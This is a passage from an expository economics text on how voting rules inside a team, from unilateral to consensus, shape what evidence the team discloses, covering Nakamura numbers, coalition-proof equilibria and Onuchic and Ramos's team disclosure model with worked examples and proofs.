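The unilateral and consensus rules are the $k$-of-$n$ rules with $k=1$ and $k=n$. Under the unilateral rule, any member can release the evidence and nobody can stop them. Under the consensus rule, every member is a veto player but nobody can release the evidence alone. A leader can both release the evidence alone and veto its release, while under a two-of-three rule no single member can do either.

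Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, note that under unanimous voting each player can force a refusal alone. A team that needs consensus to disclose information therefore lets any one member keep it concealed.

In a team of two, the rule comes down to $D(\{1\})$ and $D(\{2\})$, the chances of disclosure when only one member recommends it. Suppose the members settle disagreements by tossing a coin, so that both numbers are one half. Neither member can release or block the evidence alone, but a member who refuses lowers the chance of disclosure from 1 to one half. That member is pivotal without being a veto player. If the members themselves randomise, recommending disclosure with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the chance of disclosure is

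$$d=x_1x_2+x_1(1-x_2)\,D(\{1\})+(1-x_1)x_2\,D(\{2\})$$

Real deliberation is rarely a single vote. Onuchic and Ramos treat $D$ as a summary of all the formal rules and conversations that turn individual opinions into a decision, and they assume that the observer knows $D$. This assumption is reasonable for a committee with published rules, but less so for a startup whose founders make decisions in private.

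### Why Nash equilibrium says little about votes

Suppose three members decide by majority vote whether to release a report. Release is worth 2 to each of them and silence is worth 1. If all three vote no, a member who switches to yes is outvoted by the other two and still gets 1. No member gains by switching alone, so all three voting no is a Nash equilibrium, even though they all prefer release.

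Five of the eight possible combinations of votes are Nash equilibria: the unanimous no, the unanimous yes and the three with exactly two yes votes. A unanimous yes would still be an equilibrium if all three members wanted to keep the report secret. Either result can therefore be a Nash equilibrium, whatever the members prefer.

A unanimous no is a Nash equilibrium under any rule that requires at least two votes for release, not only majority rule. Under the unilateral rule, it is not an equilibrium if someone wants the report released, because that person could release it alone.

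Onuchic and Ramos deal with this differently in two versions of their paper. In the December 2023 version, members make their recommendations as if they were pivotal. They recommend disclosure if they would get more from it than from silence, and concealment if they would get less. This rules out the unanimous no in the example, because each member would vote yes if that vote decided the result.

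In the May 2023 draft, Onuchic and Ramos instead test every subgroup whose members could change the decision by making the same recommendation, given what the others recommend. If all members of such a subgroup would gain from disclosure, they must all recommend it, and if all would lose, they must all recommend concealment. In the example, any two members could release the report together, so unanimously recommending concealment fails this test too. Onuchic and Ramos prove that any equilibrium that passes the test leads to the same team decisions as one in which each member recommends what they prefer.

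### Why a profitable joint switch holds in a yes-or-no vote

The subgroup test does not check whether a subgroup's members would keep to their agreement. This omission matters in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a yes-or-no vote.

Suppose the votes fully determine whether the action goes ahead, and each member's payoff depends only on that result. Each member then has at most two possible payoffs. If a joint switch benefits everyone who makes it, it moves each of them from the lower payoff to the higher one. No smaller coalition among them can then gain from a further change, so the switch is self-enforcing.

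The strong test counts every joint switch that benefits the subgroup making it, while the coalition-proof test counts only those that are also self-enforcing. A yes-or-no vote has only two possible results, so players who gain by changing the result together can't gain more by breaking their pact, and the strong and coalition-proof equilibria are the same. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible results, and a player who has gained from a pact can gain more by breaking it.

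The equilibria also coincide when chance plays a part. A joint switch might raise the probability of release from 20% to 60% and still leave its members with more to gain. Since they all want release, they could all recommend it with certainty instead. None of them could then raise the probability further, and none would want to lower it. So any coalition that has a profitable switch also has a self-enforcing one.

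In a strong or coalition-proof equilibrium, **an action fails only if the members who do not want it form a blocking coalition**. Otherwise, the members who want it would form a winning coalition, and they could all vote yes and gain. By the same reasoning, the action goes ahead only if its opponents do not form a blocking coalition.

If no member is indifferent, preferences and the voting rule determine the result. Suppose three members of a committee of five want to release a report and two do not. The report comes out if release takes three votes and stays secret if it takes four. There is always an equilibrium with this result, in which everyone votes for what they want. Only members who dislike the result could gain by changing it, and they are already voting against it. Yes-or-no votes therefore avoid the problem of the partner game, in which no plan is coalition-proof.

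A joint action may either pass or fail when its supporters can't carry it without the indifferent members and its opponents can't block it without them.

The argument fails if payoffs also depend on how people vote. Suppose again that three members decide by majority, release is worth 2 and silence 1, but voting yes now lowers a member's payoff by 0.5. If all three switch from no to yes, each gets 1.5 instead of 1. This switch is not self-enforcing, because any one of them could then switch back and get 2, since the other two votes are enough for release. A switch by only two members is self-enforcing, because the release fails if either backs out. Adding 0.5 to a member's payoff for voting no would create the same incentive to switch back.

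### A third option: release, redact or withhold

A team may also be able to release a redacted version of its evidence. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay must decide what to do with a report. Dana wants the public to know as much as possible. Eli wants to protect a source named in the report. Fay would rather publish nothing, but thinks a redacted report would look worse than a complete one.

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
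|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | Release | Redact | Withhold |
| **Eli** | Redact | Withhold | Release |
| **Fay** | Withhold | Release | Redact |

Dana and Fay prefer release to redaction, Dana and Eli prefer redaction to withholding, and Eli and Fay prefer withholding to release. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the team chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

With three options, the strong and coalition-proof tests can also give different results. Suppose each member names one option and the team adopts any option that at least two members name. If all three name different options, the report stays secret. None of the three options can result from a strong Nash equilibrium, because two members can always switch together to something they both prefer. But redaction can result from a coalition-proof equilibrium.

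Suppose Dana and Eli name redaction and Fay names withholding. Eli has no reason to change his choice, and neither Dana nor Fay can gain by changing theirs alone. Dana and Fay would both gain by naming release together. But if they agreed to do that, Fay could go back to naming withholding. All three would then have named different options, and the report would stay secret, which is what Fay wants most. Because Fay would have reason to break the agreement, it is not self-enforcing, and the team publishes the redacted report, her last choice.

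The other two options are less secure. If Dana and Fay plan to release the report, Eli and Fay can switch to withholding it, and neither would gain by switching back. If Eli and Fay plan to withhold it, Dana and Eli can switch to redacting it, and again neither would gain by switching back.

### How many options a voting rule can handle

In 1979 Kenjiro Nakamura found a general condition for avoiding such cycles. One option dominates another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions for which no single member belongs to all of them. Nakamura proved that an undominated option exists for all possible preferences if and only if there are fewer options than this number. Kumabe and Mihara restate and extend his theorem.

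If there are fewer options than this number, no cycle can occur when every member has consistent preferences. Each step in a cycle, from one option to the next, has the support of a winning coalition. A cycle has at most as many steps as there are options, so these coalitions share a member. That member would have to prefer every option in the cycle to the one before it, including the first to the last, so their preferences would be circular.

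If there are at least as many options as the Nakamura number, some set of preferences produces a cycle. Such a cycle can be built from the smallest set of winning coalitions with no common member, with each coalition supporting one step. Each person is missing from at least one of these coalitions, so they can oppose that coalition's step, support all the others, and still rank the options consistently. Any extra options can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking. For Dana, Eli and Fay, the three pairs are winning coalitions with no common member, and each person opposes exactly one step of the cycle.

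For a $k$-of-$n$ rule, Freixas and Kurz give the formula

$$\nu=\left\lceil\frac{n}{n-k}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $\nu$ is infinite if $k=n$. A winning coalition can leave out at most $n-k$ members. To have no member in common, the coalitions must between them leave out all $n$ members at least once, which takes at least $n/(n-k)$ coalitions.

The formula gives these results for a committee of five:

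| Votes needed to win | Members needed to block | Nakamura number | Most options with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | Infinite | Any number |

In the first two rows, a group can fail to settle on a decision even when it has only two options. Freixas and Kurz describe a committee in which some members want version A of a proposal, the others want version B, and either side can change the current version, so the committee could switch between the two forever.

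A team that lets any member release its evidence does not have this problem. Nakamura's theorem assumes that the same winning coalitions can replace any option with any other, but no coalition can take back evidence that the observer has already seen.

As the table shows, easier blocking makes cycles less likely but deadlock more likely. Kumabe and Mihara show that if no single member decides everything, a group choosing among three or more options is guaranteed an undominated choice only if it can split into two opposing sides that are both too weak to win. In a committee of five that needs four votes, a group of three and a group of two can each stop the other's proposal, but neither can carry its own.

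### What a veto player protects

The Nakamura number is infinite exactly when the group has a veto player. Every winning coalition then includes that player, so every change has to leave that player better off. The group can never return to an option it has abandoned, because returning would leave the veto player worse off.

Suppose the team can change its plan only if Dana and at least one colleague agree. If the plan is to withhold the report, Dana and Eli will change the plan to redaction. Dana and Fay will then change it to release. The changes stop there because Eli and Fay, who would both rather withhold the report, cannot change the plan without Dana.

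If Fay has the veto instead, the report stays secret from the start, although Dana and Eli would both prefer to publish a redacted version. No option can dominate a veto player's favourite, so a group that starts with it will keep it, however many others want something else.

This reasoning assumes that members consider only the next change. When Dana has the veto, Eli might foresee that redaction will lead to full release, which is Eli's last choice. Eli would then refuse redaction, and the report would stay secret. A member who looks ahead may block a change that would be an improvement if no other change followed.

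A veto protects whatever will happen if the group adopts nothing, which is not always the current situation. On 30 October 2026, the Security Council voted on two draft resolutions about the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate was about to expire. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the American draft would have ended the mission on 30 April 2027 and supported Moroccan sovereignty over the territory. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year.

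According to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), the American draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft then won only three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions, so it failed without a veto. Both drafts would have extended the mission by at least six months. Because the Council adopted neither, it left the mandate to expire the next day.

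A team that holds evidence stays silent by default. A blocking coalition can keep it silent, but the value of silence to each member depends on what the observer infers from it.

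## The team disclosure game, step by step

Team members decide which outcomes to conceal by considering their payoff from silence. That payoff depends on what the observer infers from silence, which in turn depends on which outcomes the team would conceal. Onuchic and Ramos model this as a game in which the members' plans and the observer's expectations must be consistent with each other.

### From the outcome to the payoffs

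The game has five steps:

1. Chance draws an outcome $\omega=(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n)$, with one value for each of the $n$ members. The members and the observer know the probability $\mu(\omega)$ of every outcome.
2. All the members see the outcome. Member $i$ recommends disclosure with probability $x_i(\omega)$ and concealment otherwise.
3. The disclosure rule $D$ turns the recommendations into a decision.
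4. The observer sees either the outcome or the team's silence.
5. If the team disclosed, member $i$ gets $\omega_i$. If it stayed silent, member $i$ gets the observer's average estimate of $\omega_i$.

Members may randomise, and so may the rule, so the third step produces a probability of disclosure for each outcome:

$$d(\omega)=\sum_{X\subseteq N}\Pi_X(\omega)\,D(X)$$

Here $\Pi_X(\omega)$ is the probability that the members of $X$, and nobody else, recommend disclosure.

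A value can stand for a reputation, as with the engineers and marketers, or for a stake in someone else's decision. In the May 2023 draft, Onuchic and Ramos describe a politician who asks a team of experts where to build a power plant. The experts live in the area, and each wants the plant far from home. A report's value to an expert is how much the expert would like the site it points to.

The team discloses either the whole outcome or nothing. Each member has at least two possible values, and every combination of the members' values can occur. This excludes teams whose members always do well or badly together. Those teams need separate treatment.

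The observer's estimate after silence is the no-disclosure belief:

$$\omega_i^{ND}=\frac{\sum_{\omega}\omega_i\,(1-d(\omega))\,\mu(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega}(1-d(\omega))\,\mu(\omega)}$$

This is the formula for the lone inventor with two changes. The observer calculates it separately for each member, and the chance of silence, $1-d(\omega)$, now depends on the whole team and its rule. If the team never stays silent, the denominator is zero and Bayes' rule does not determine what the observer should believe.

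### What each member recommends

After chance draws an outcome, the members vote yes or no on disclosing it. Member $i$ gets $\omega_i$ if disclosure passes and $\omega_i^{ND}$ if it fails. The observer cannot see the members change their plans, so a coalition that changes its plans takes the observer's no-disclosure belief as given. Payoffs then depend only on the result of the vote, and the strong and coalition-proof tests give the same result.

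In symbols, the subgroup test from the May 2023 draft comes to the following. It applies to every outcome and to every subgroup $I$, which for the test to work must include the whole team. If

$$D(1_I,x_{-I}(\omega))>D(0_I,x_{-I}(\omega)),$$

then

$$\min_{i\in I}\,(\omega_i-\omega_i^{ND})>0\ \Rightarrow\ x_I(\omega)=1_I,$$

$$\max_{i\in I}\,(\omega_i-\omega_i^{ND})<0\ \Rightarrow\ x_I(\omega)=0_I.$$

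Here $1_I$ means that everyone in $I$ recommends disclosure, $0_I$ means that everyone in $I$ recommends concealment, and $x_{-I}(\omega)$ means that the other members follow their plans. The first line identifies the pivotal subgroups. A pivotal subgroup must recommend disclosure if every member of it gains from disclosure, and concealment if every member loses from disclosure.

By August 2023, Onuchic and Ramos had replaced this test with a condition on individuals, which the December version keeps. Each member recommends as if pivotal:

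$$\omega_i>\omega_i^{ND}\Rightarrow x_i(\omega)=1,\qquad \omega_i<\omega_i^{ND}\Rightarrow x_i(\omega)=0$$

This is a threshold strategy, with the no-disclosure belief as the threshold.

The May condition leads to the same decisions, because members who can carry or block disclosure together must use that power whenever all of them gain by it. Under either condition, if no member is indifferent,

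$$d(\omega)=D(H(\omega)),\qquad H(\omega)=\{i:\omega_i>\omega_i^{ND}\}.$$

The set $H(\omega)$ contains the members who do better from disclosure than from silence.

When members are indifferent, each member's recommendation must also depend only on their own value. Onuchic and Ramos show in the May draft what could happen without this condition. Members A, B and C decide by majority, and each has a value of 0 or 1 with equal chances. A and B recommend concealment only when both have a 0, and C always recommends disclosure. If the team discloses nothing, observers learn that A and B have 0s but learn nothing about C, so they expect values of 0, 0 and 1/2. A and B are indifferent whenever they have a 0, so they lose nothing by coordinating, and C has no influence.

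The team would make the same decisions if each member made recommendations based on their own value, A and B could each disclose alone, and C had no say. (If A and B each had a veto, which the draft says they would need, the team would also conceal outcomes in which only one of them has a 0.) Onuchic and Ramos prefer to build any such coordination into the rule.

### Two members, each with a 0 or a 1

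The smallest example has two members, each with a value of 0 or 1. The two values are equally likely and independent across members, so the four outcomes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) each have a probability of one quarter. Each member recommends disclosure if their value is 1 and concealment if it is 0.

| Disclosure rule | Outcomes the team conceals | Chance of disclosure | No-disclosure beliefs |
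|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | (0, 0) | 3/4 | (0, 0) |
| Member 1 leads | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1/2 | (0, 1/2) |
| Consensus | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1/4 | (1/3, 1/3) |

Under the unilateral rule, silence means that both members have a 0. The observer knows the outcome exactly, so this still counts as full disclosure. When member 1 leads, silence shows that member 1 has a 0 but gives no information about member 2, so the observer's belief about member 2 stays at the average of 1/2. Under consensus, the observer knows that someone had a 0 but not who it was. Each member has a 1 in one of the three concealed outcomes, so the observer's belief about each member is 1/3.

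The consensus row is the most robust of these cases. A member with a 0 gets 1/3 from silence and 0 from disclosure, so they strictly prefer to block. A member with a 1 strictly prefers to disclose. A leader with a 0, by contrast, gets 0 either way, and if leaders broke this tie by disclosing, the observer would learn everything.

The three rules are special cases of one formula. If the team discloses with probability $a$ when only member 1 recommends it and with probability $b$ when only member 2 does, the beliefs are

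$$\omega_1^{ND}=\frac{1-a}{3-a-b},\qquad \omega_2^{ND}=\frac{1-b}{3-a-b}.$$

If a team settles disagreements by tossing a fair coin, then $a=b=\tfrac12$ and both beliefs are 1/4. The team discloses half the time, like a team with a leader, but the observer draws different conclusions from its silence.

The disclosure rule doesn't change a member's average payoff, because the observer's estimates are right on average. Under consensus, a member gets 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, which averages 1/2, the same as under full disclosure. But consensus shifts payoff from members with a 1 to members with a 0. A member with a 0 gets 1/3 instead of 0. A member with a 1 gets 2/3 on average instead of 1, because a colleague blocks the release half the time.

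Members with poor results block the disclosure of their colleagues' good results, so observers cannot tell the two groups apart. This resembles Dye's model, in which inventors with poor results stay silent and look the same as inventors who have nothing to show.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The example illustrates a general result, which Onuchic and Ramos call Theorem 1. An equilibrium has full disclosure if the observer always ends up knowing the outcome, which allows the team to stay silent after one outcome at most. In the December version, the theorem has three parts:

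1. Under every disclosure rule, full disclosure is an equilibrium.
2. If a member can disclose alone, then in every equilibrium without full disclosure the observer reads silence as that member's worst value.
3. If some members cannot disclose alone, there is an equilibrium without full disclosure in which the belief about each of them is above their worst value.

For the first part, suppose the observer would take silence to mean that every member has the worst possible value. No member can lose by disclosing, so all of them recommend it after every outcome, and the team discloses because its rule follows unanimous recommendations. Since the team is never silent, the observer never sees evidence against this belief, though the belief may still be unreasonable.

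The second part is the unravelling argument applied to one member. Suppose member 1 can disclose alone and the belief about member 1 is above the worst value. Member 1 discloses everything better than the belief, so in every outcome the team conceals, member 1's value is at or below the belief. The belief is the average of these values, so they would all have to equal it.

If we take any outcome that the team sometimes conceals and replace member 1's value with the worst one, member 1 recommends concealing the new outcome. The others recommend what they did before, because they look only at their own values. The team therefore conceals the new outcome at least as often as the original. This pulls the average below the supposed belief, which is a contradiction.

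The third part requires finding plans and beliefs that fit each other. Begin with any plan for each member and any belief between that member's worst and best values. The only restriction is that members recommend concealment when they have their worst value, which can never cost them anything. Then revise both:

1. Given the beliefs, each member recommends disclosure above the belief and concealment below it. At the belief itself, any probability is allowed.
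2. Given the plans, the rule determines which outcomes the team conceals, and the formula for the no-disclosure belief gives the observer's new estimates.

The formula never divides by zero, because when everyone has their worst value, everyone recommends concealment and the team stays silent. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this revision, meaning a combination of plans and beliefs that the revision can leave unchanged.

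Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. It applies because a small change in the plans makes only a small change in the beliefs, and because an indifferent member can choose disclosure with any probability, which avoids a sudden jump from concealment to disclosure. Onuchic and Ramos apply the theorem to the beliefs alone, but its conditions are easier to check if the plans are included.

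The last step is to show that the fixed point conceals something. If a member cannot disclose alone and all the others have their worst values, the others recommend concealment, so there is some chance of silence whatever this member's value is. Silence therefore sometimes conceals the member's best value as well as the worst, and the member's average value given silence must be above the worst.

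This proof shows that unravelling fails when a member needs a colleague's consent to disclose. The member's silence then covers some good news that the member wanted to release, whereas a single sender's silence covers only what the sender chose to hide.

### Values on a longer scale

With only two possible values, it is always clear what a member will recommend. A longer scale lets us see where unravelling stops. Suppose each of two members has a value of 0, 1, 2 or 3, as the inventor's prototype did, and disclosure needs consensus. The members' values are independent, and all four values are equally likely.

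| Values that each member blocks | No-disclosure belief | Chance of disclosure | Does the plan hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 9/16 | Yes |
| 0 and 1 | 1.17 | 1/4 | Yes |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1.40 | 1/16 | No: a member with a 2 would rather disclose |

Besides full disclosure, there are three equilibria. In the first, the observer values silence at 0.86, so a member with a 1 wants to disclose, which in turn makes silence worth 0.86. In the second, the observer values silence at 1.17, so a member with a 1 wants to conceal, which makes silence worth 1.17. In the third, the observer values silence at exactly 1, and members with a 1 recommend concealment a third of the time. Theorem 1 guarantees at least one equilibrium with concealment, but it does not determine how many there are or which one a team will reach.

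In slides from April 2024, Onuchic and Ramos draw the two-member case as a square, with one member's value along the bottom and the other's up the side. Each no-disclosure belief marks off a strip of outcomes that one member wants to conceal. Under the unilateral rule, the team conceals only the corner where the strips overlap, while under consensus it conceals both strips.

The picture also helps when the values can be any numbers between 0 and 1, independent and equally likely. Suppose both members block everything below a cut-off $t$, which must equal the no-disclosure belief. Under consensus the condition is

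$$t=\frac{1+t-t^2}{2(2-t)},$$

and its solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.38. The team discloses when both values are above the cut-off, which also happens about 38% of the time.

If the cut-off were almost zero, the two strips would be thin and equal in size. Member 1's value would be close to 0 in one strip and would average 1/2 in the other. The belief about member 1 would therefore be about 1/4, far above the cut-off, and members with low values would start to block again. By contrast, a leader who blocks everything below $t$ has an average value of $t/2$ when the team is silent. This is below $t$, so the leader's cut-off falls all the way to zero.

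When values are continuous, a leader therefore conceals nothing of consequence, because the chance of having exactly the worst value is zero. In the two-value example, the leader's concealment mattered because the worst value had a probability of one half. Onuchic and Ramos state in the May draft that, with continuous values, an equilibrium without full disclosure can exist only if no member can disclose alone. Even then, it may not exist if the values are too closely correlated.

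### How the rule changes the amount disclosed

Adding a third member lets us vary the number of votes needed. Each member again has a 0 or a 1, independently and with equal probability, so there are eight possible outcomes.

| Votes needed to disclose | Outcomes the team conceals | Chance of disclosure | No-disclosure belief about each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
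| 3 | 7 | 1/8 | 3/7 |

If two votes are needed, the team conceals the outcome with no 1s and the three outcomes with a single 1. Each member has a 1 in one of these four outcomes, so the belief that any given member has a 1 is 1/4. If all three votes are needed, the team conceals everything except (1, 1, 1), and each member has a 1 in three of the seven concealed outcomes.

For any $k$-of-$n$ rule with these values, the belief is

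$$\omega^{ND}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\Pr(\text{at most }k-2\text{ of the other }n-1\text{ members have a 1})}{\Pr(\text{at most }k-1\text{ of all }n\text{ members have a 1})}$$

In a committee of five that needs consensus, the chance of disclosure is 1/32, and the observer's belief about each member after silence is 15/31, just below the average of 1/2. When every member of a large group has a veto, silence is so common that the observer learns almost nothing from it about any one person.

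Onuchic and Ramos prove in the May draft that, with two possible values, an easier rule leads to more disclosure. A new rule is easier if every coalition that could bring about disclosure under the old rule still can. For any equilibrium under the old rule, the easier rule has one that discloses every outcome at least as often. In the equilibria with concealment, members with high values recommend disclosure and members with low values recommend concealment under both rules, so the easier rule only adds to the outcomes the team discloses.

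In the longer run, a change of rule can also alter what members recommend. Suppose the two members with values from 0 to 3 both block 0 and 1, but a disagreement now leads to disclosure 60% of the time instead of never. The team conceals fewer good values, so the belief falls from 1.17 to about 0.94. Members with a 1 then prefer disclosure and stop blocking, which increases disclosure further.

These comparisons concern equilibria with concealment. Full disclosure is an equilibrium under every rule, so a strict rule allows concealment but doesn't guarantee it. Some rules can't be ranked this way. In the two-value example, a leader and a majority of three both disclose half the time, but they conceal different outcomes.

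### When members do well or badly together

So far, the members' values have been independent, but colleagues on a joint project often succeed or fail together, so they have less to disagree about. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ two members share a single value, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that otherwise their values are independent. Under consensus, the chance of disclosure is $(1+\rho)/4$ and the no-disclosure belief is $(1-\rho)/(3-\rho)$.

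| Chance of a shared value | Chance of disclosure | No-disclosure belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

As $\rho$ rises, a member with a 1 is less likely to have a colleague with a 0 who blocks the release. Silence then more often means that both have a 0, so the belief falls. In the last row the team is silent only when both values are 0, and the observer learns everything.

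If members' preferences are perfectly correlated, so that they all rank the outcomes in the same way, unravelling returns under any rule. The members all prefer disclosure or all prefer silence, and a unanimous recommendation is decisive under every rule. The team therefore behaves like a single sender, and blocking power makes no difference because members never disagree about whether to disclose.

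More correlation does not always raise the chance of disclosure. If two of three votes are needed and all three members share a value with probability $\rho$, the team discloses half the time whatever the value of $\rho$. But as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the chance that the team discloses when a given member has a 1 rises from 3/4 to 1, and the observer's belief that this member has a 1 when the team does not disclose falls from 1/4 to 0. Under the unilateral rule, two members disclose less often as correlation rises, because they are more likely to both have a 0, but the observer learns the outcome whether or not they disclose it.

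In the May draft, Onuchic and Ramos state a general result that higher correlation makes the team more likely to disclose a member's high value and to conceal a low one. The result applies to members with two possible values and to equilibria in which silence leaves the observer unsure about every member. However, they measure correlation between pairs of members, which is enough for a team of two but not for larger teams.

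Under consensus, the chance of disclosure depends on how often every member has a 1 at the same time. Suppose there are three members and, almost always, either nobody has a 1 or exactly two members do, with these four possibilities equally likely. Any two members' values are then almost independent, but all three hardly ever have a 1 together, so the team hardly ever discloses. With fully independent values, it would disclose one time in eight. Adding a 10% chance that all three share a value would make every pair positively correlated but raise the chance of disclosure to only about 5%.

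### Senders who do not need each other's consent

In earlier economic studies of several senders addressing the same audience, each sender could speak without the others' permission. Onuchic and Ramos compare this to the unilateral rule. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a member who discloses under the unilateral rule reveals the whole team's outcome, while separate senders may each hold their own evidence.

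In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, each sender may have separate evidence about a question with two possible answers, or none, and wants to push a decision maker's belief in a particular direction. If sending and withholding evidence are both free, each sender uses the same cut-off as they would alone, because giving the decision maker the most favourable starting point is best whatever the others reveal. By contrast, adding a member to a consensus team with independent values of 0 or 1 halves the chance of disclosure, even though disclosure is free.

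Separate senders do affect one another once disclosure carries a penalty. Suppose a sender wants the decision maker to believe that the answer is yes. The sender's evidence makes yes 70% likely, and silence would leave the decision maker at 60%. If the penalty for disclosing is equivalent to 10 percentage points, a lone sender is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

Suppose a second sender, who is certain to reveal the truth, joins the game. The first sender expects the decision maker to become certain of yes with probability 0.7 and certain of no otherwise, so silence is worth 70% on average. Disclosure is still worth 60% after its cost, so the first sender stays silent. A second sender who reveals only part of the truth also makes silence more attractive, but to a lesser degree. The decision maker can be worse off with two senders than with one, even if the senders want opposite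 things.

A penalty for concealment reverses the effect. If the sender's evidence makes yes only 50% likely, silence would leave the decision maker at 60%, and concealment carries a 10-point penalty, then a lone sender is again indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. With a truthful second sender, silence is worth 50% minus the 10-point penalty, or 40%, so the first sender discloses. In both cases, other people's evidence changes the reward for disclosing, but nobody can stop a sender from doing so.

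### One sender with two kinds of news

An observer can also be unsure what silence means when a single sender has evidence on several matters. Onuchic and Ramos point to a 2018 model by Giorgio Martini, in which the sender cares separately about the observer's opinion on each matter. The sender may then hide some evidence if its preferences are sufficiently convex, meaning that it prefers a balanced pair of opinions to a lopsided one.

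Suppose one inventor has two prototypes, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and must show both or neither. If the inventor's payoff is the sum of the observer's two estimates, unravelling works as usual. An inventor with a 1 and a 0 gets 1 by showing them, but would get only 2/3 by staying silent if the observer then estimated each prototype at 1/3.

If the payoff is instead the sum of the square roots of the estimates, showing a 1 and a 0 still yields 1, but silence yields about 1.15. The inventor therefore conceals everything except two 1s, and the beliefs after silence are 1/3 each, as in a team of two that needs consensus.

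The resemblance ends when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a success with the first prototype is worth 10 instead of 1. Showing a 10 and a 0 now yields about 3.2, while silence with beliefs of 10/3 and 1/3 would yield about 2.4. The inventor therefore discloses, and the remaining silence unravels too. In a consensus team with the same values, the member with the 0 still gets 1/3 from silence and nothing from disclosure, so that member blocks the release. Onuchic and Ramos conclude that a single sender, even with suitably chosen preferences, cannot in general reproduce a team. A single sender can accept a loss on one matter for a larger gain on another, whereas a veto player in this model gets no share of a colleague's gain.

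## Which equilibrium to expect: how silence may be read

The team disclosure game has a full-disclosure equilibrium under every rule. Unless every member can disclose alone, it also has an equilibrium in which the team conceals some outcomes. Predicting what a team will do therefore requires a reason to choose between them.

Full disclosure looks doubtful when a team needs consensus to disclose. In the example of the two members who each have a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, it depends on the observer reading silence as proof that both have a 0. Experience never corrects this belief because the team is never silent. Yet either member could have blocked the release alone, so an observer who did see the team stay silent would have little reason to conclude that both had a 0.

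Economists have proposed several tests of the beliefs an observer may form from silence. Onuchic and Ramos require that the team's own rule could have produced the belief. Gieczewski and Titova, who study a single sender, reject an equilibrium if some of the sender's possible types could persuade the observer to abandon the belief that supports it.

### Beliefs that the rule could produce

In the December 2023 version of their paper, Onuchic and Ramos call a no-disclosure belief consistent with the disclosure rule if the members could have followed some set of plans that meets three conditions:

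1. Each member's recommendation depends only on that member's own value.
2. When the rule turns these recommendations into decisions, the team is silent at least some of the time.
3. Bayes' rule, applied to those decisions, gives the belief.

The plans don't have to be sensible. A member's plan could even be to conceal good values and disclose bad ones. The idea follows the structural consistency of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who argued in 1982 that a belief about an unexpected event should fit some account of how it came about.

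In the consensus example, suppose member 1 blocks a 0 with probability $p$, member 2 blocks a 0 with probability $q$, and neither blocks a 1. The beliefs after silence are

$$\omega_1^{ND}=\frac{q}{2p+2q-pq},\qquad \omega_2^{ND}=\frac{p}{2p+2q-pq}.$$

Both beliefs could be 0 only if $p$ and $q$ were both 0, but then the team would never be silent. The two beliefs always add up to at least 1/2, even if the members also block some 1s. No plans of this kind can produce the belief that supports full disclosure, so full disclosure fails the test.

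This result depends heavily on the first condition. Both members see the whole outcome, so they could agree to conceal only (0, 0). Silence would then mean that both had a 0, and full disclosure would pass the test. Anyone who expects colleagues to coordinate their refusals this way has a reason to doubt the test.

### When blocking is easier than disclosing

Onuchic and Ramos identify exactly which rules make full disclosure fail. They say that disclosure requires more consensus than concealing if every coalition that can both carry and block disclosure contains a smaller one that can block it but not carry it. In symbols, for every $I$ with $D(I)=1$ and $D(N\setminus I)<1$, there is a smaller $J\subset I$ with

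$$D(N\setminus J)<1\quad\text{and}\quad D(J)<1.$$

If chance plays a part in the rule, "carry" here means making disclosure certain and "block" means making silence possible.

In a team of two, the condition holds when neither member can guarantee disclosure alone. It therefore holds under consensus or if the team settles disagreements by tossing a coin, but not if the team has a leader or if either member can disclose alone.

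Their Theorem 2 states that a full-disclosure equilibrium with consistent beliefs exists if and only if disclosure does not require more consensus than concealing. For two members, the proof begins with the case in which neither can be sure of disclosing alone:

1. Full disclosure requires the worst possible belief about both members. If the belief about member 1 were any better, member 1 would block their own worst value. The block would sometimes succeed whatever value member 2 had, so silence would cover more than one outcome.
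2. No plans can produce that belief. For the team to be silent, at least one member, say member 1, must sometimes recommend concealment. Member 1 ignores member 2's value, and member 1's refusal can succeed without help. Silence therefore sometimes covers member 2's best value, and the belief about member 2 must be above the worst.

Now suppose member 1 can disclose alone. Suppose also that member 2 always recommends concealment, while member 1 recommends it only when their own value is the worst possible. Silence then shows that member 1 has the worst value but, if the values are independent, gives no information about member 2's. With values of 0 and 1, the observer's beliefs after silence are 0 for member 1 and 1/2 for member 2. Given these beliefs, member 1 has no reason to conceal anything and can disclose without member 2's help, so the team discloses everything. The rule could have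 produced the beliefs that support this outcome.

The argument for larger teams is similar. In a team of four that needs three votes, any two members can block. Full disclosure requires the worst belief about at least three members, because any two members who were believed to be better would block together whenever both had their worst values. But silence needs only two refusals, so at least one of those three members need not have refused. The team would have been silent even if that member had done well, so the belief about that member can't be the worst.

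Under a $k$-of-$n$ rule, carrying takes $k$ members and blocking takes $n-k+1$. Full disclosure passes the test when blocking takes at least as many members as carrying:

$$k\le n-k+1,\quad\text{or}\quad k\le\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

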